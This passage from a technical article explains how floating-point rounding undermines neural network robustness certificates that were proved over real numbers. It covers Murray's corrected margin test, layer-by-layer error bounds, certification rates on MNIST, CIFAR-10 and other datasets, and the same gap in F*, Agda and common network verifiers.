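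Let m̂ be the margin that the running network computes at x. The argument goes from this margin to the real-valued one, across to a nearby input x′, and back to the running network:

1. The real margin at x is at least m̂ − E₁, where E₁ bounds the rounding error at x.
2. The real margin at x′ is at least m̂ − E₁ − Lε.
3. The running network's margin at x′ is at least m̂ − E₁ − Lε − E₂, where E₂ bounds the rounding error at every input within ε of x.

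The corrected condition is therefore

m̂ − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

If L = 4 and ε = 0.1, as before, and the two error bounds add up to 0.03, a margin of 0.5 still passes with 0.07 to spare. A margin of 0.42 passes the old test but fails the new one, since 0.42 − 0.4 − 0.03 = −0.01.

The program calculates the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer stretches the error it receives and adds rounding errors of its own:

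new error bound = a · (old error bound) + b

Here a is close to the layer's operator norm, and b grows with the size of the values, the number of inputs to the layer and the coarseness of the number format. If a = 2, b = 0.0005 and the incoming error is at most 0.001, the outgoing error is at most 0.0025. These formulas hold only if no value exceeds the largest number the format can hold, so the program also checks each layer for overflow.

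Because these are worst-case estimates, Murray also tried a version that runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. It measures how far the 32-bit values differ from the 64-bit ones, adds a bound on the much smaller 64-bit error, and uses the result to tighten the estimates. The table gives the share of test inputs that each version certified for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic:

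| Dataset | Real-number test | Corrected test | Corrected, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The correction lowers certification by 27 points on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on most of these networks. CIFAR-10 images have more entries and a smaller radius, so the values that produce rounding errors are large compared with ε. Network size is not the main reason for the drop, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 points. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is much coarser, the corrected test certified no inputs on any network.

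The test correctly rejected every input for which Murray had found a counterexample, and it certified no inputs on the altered networks at the standard radii.

The correction did not slow the program down. Murray computed the operator norms in 64-bit arithmetic and tracked the rounding error, which reduced the time for CIFAR-10 from many hours to 19.5 seconds. Each input then took between 2 and 16 milliseconds. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, did far worse in its standard 32-bit mode, verifying 90% of MNIST images but at most 0.02% on each of the other four image networks in the comparison.

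Murray's program is less thoroughly verified than the Dafny one. He proved the theory in Rocq, assuming standard properties of matrix norms, but the program is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Its real-number part gave exactly the same results as the Dafny certifier on the three original networks, which is good evidence that this part is correct but does not test the new error bounds. Murray used AI tools to develop the proofs and the program. Rocq checks the proofs, so an AI mistake there would have to be in a definition, an axiom or a theorem statement, but a mistake in the Python code could go unnoticed.

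### The same gap in F*, Agda and network verifiers

F* proves its assertions about neurons over real numbers, so they hold for the running program only if the rounding error is too small to break them. The "and" perceptron from 2019 easily meets this condition, because its sum at the lowest corner of the region is 0.088 and 32-bit rounding would change it by less than a millionth.

StarChild's example leaves much less room for rounding error. Its assertion requires an output of exactly 0 where the weighted sum is −2, apparently the edge of the flat part of its activation function. The calculation adds numbers near 26,000, where neighbouring 32-bit floats are about 0.002 apart. If rounding moved the sum to −1.998, the output would be about 0.0005, which is harmless but would make the assertion false for the running program.

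Agda's rational numbers are exact, so they leave the same gap. In the car proof, the sensor errors, the wind and the controller's allowance of 1.25 add up to the full 3 metres, with nothing left for rounding. An engineer could reduce the allowance in the Vehicle specification to 1.24 and keep the remaining 0.01 for rounding in the network and the surrounding software. Someone would still have to prove that 0.01 is enough. Error bounds like Murray's could provide the network's part of that proof.

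Most network verifiers have the same limitation. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum and CORA among those that assume real arithmetic in the network.

A host language can also describe floating-point arithmetic directly, as George and colleagues do in TorchLean. Another approach is to translate the network into C and check it with a general program verifier that models floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight such verifiers on 912 problems. In their basic configurations, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750, while CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.
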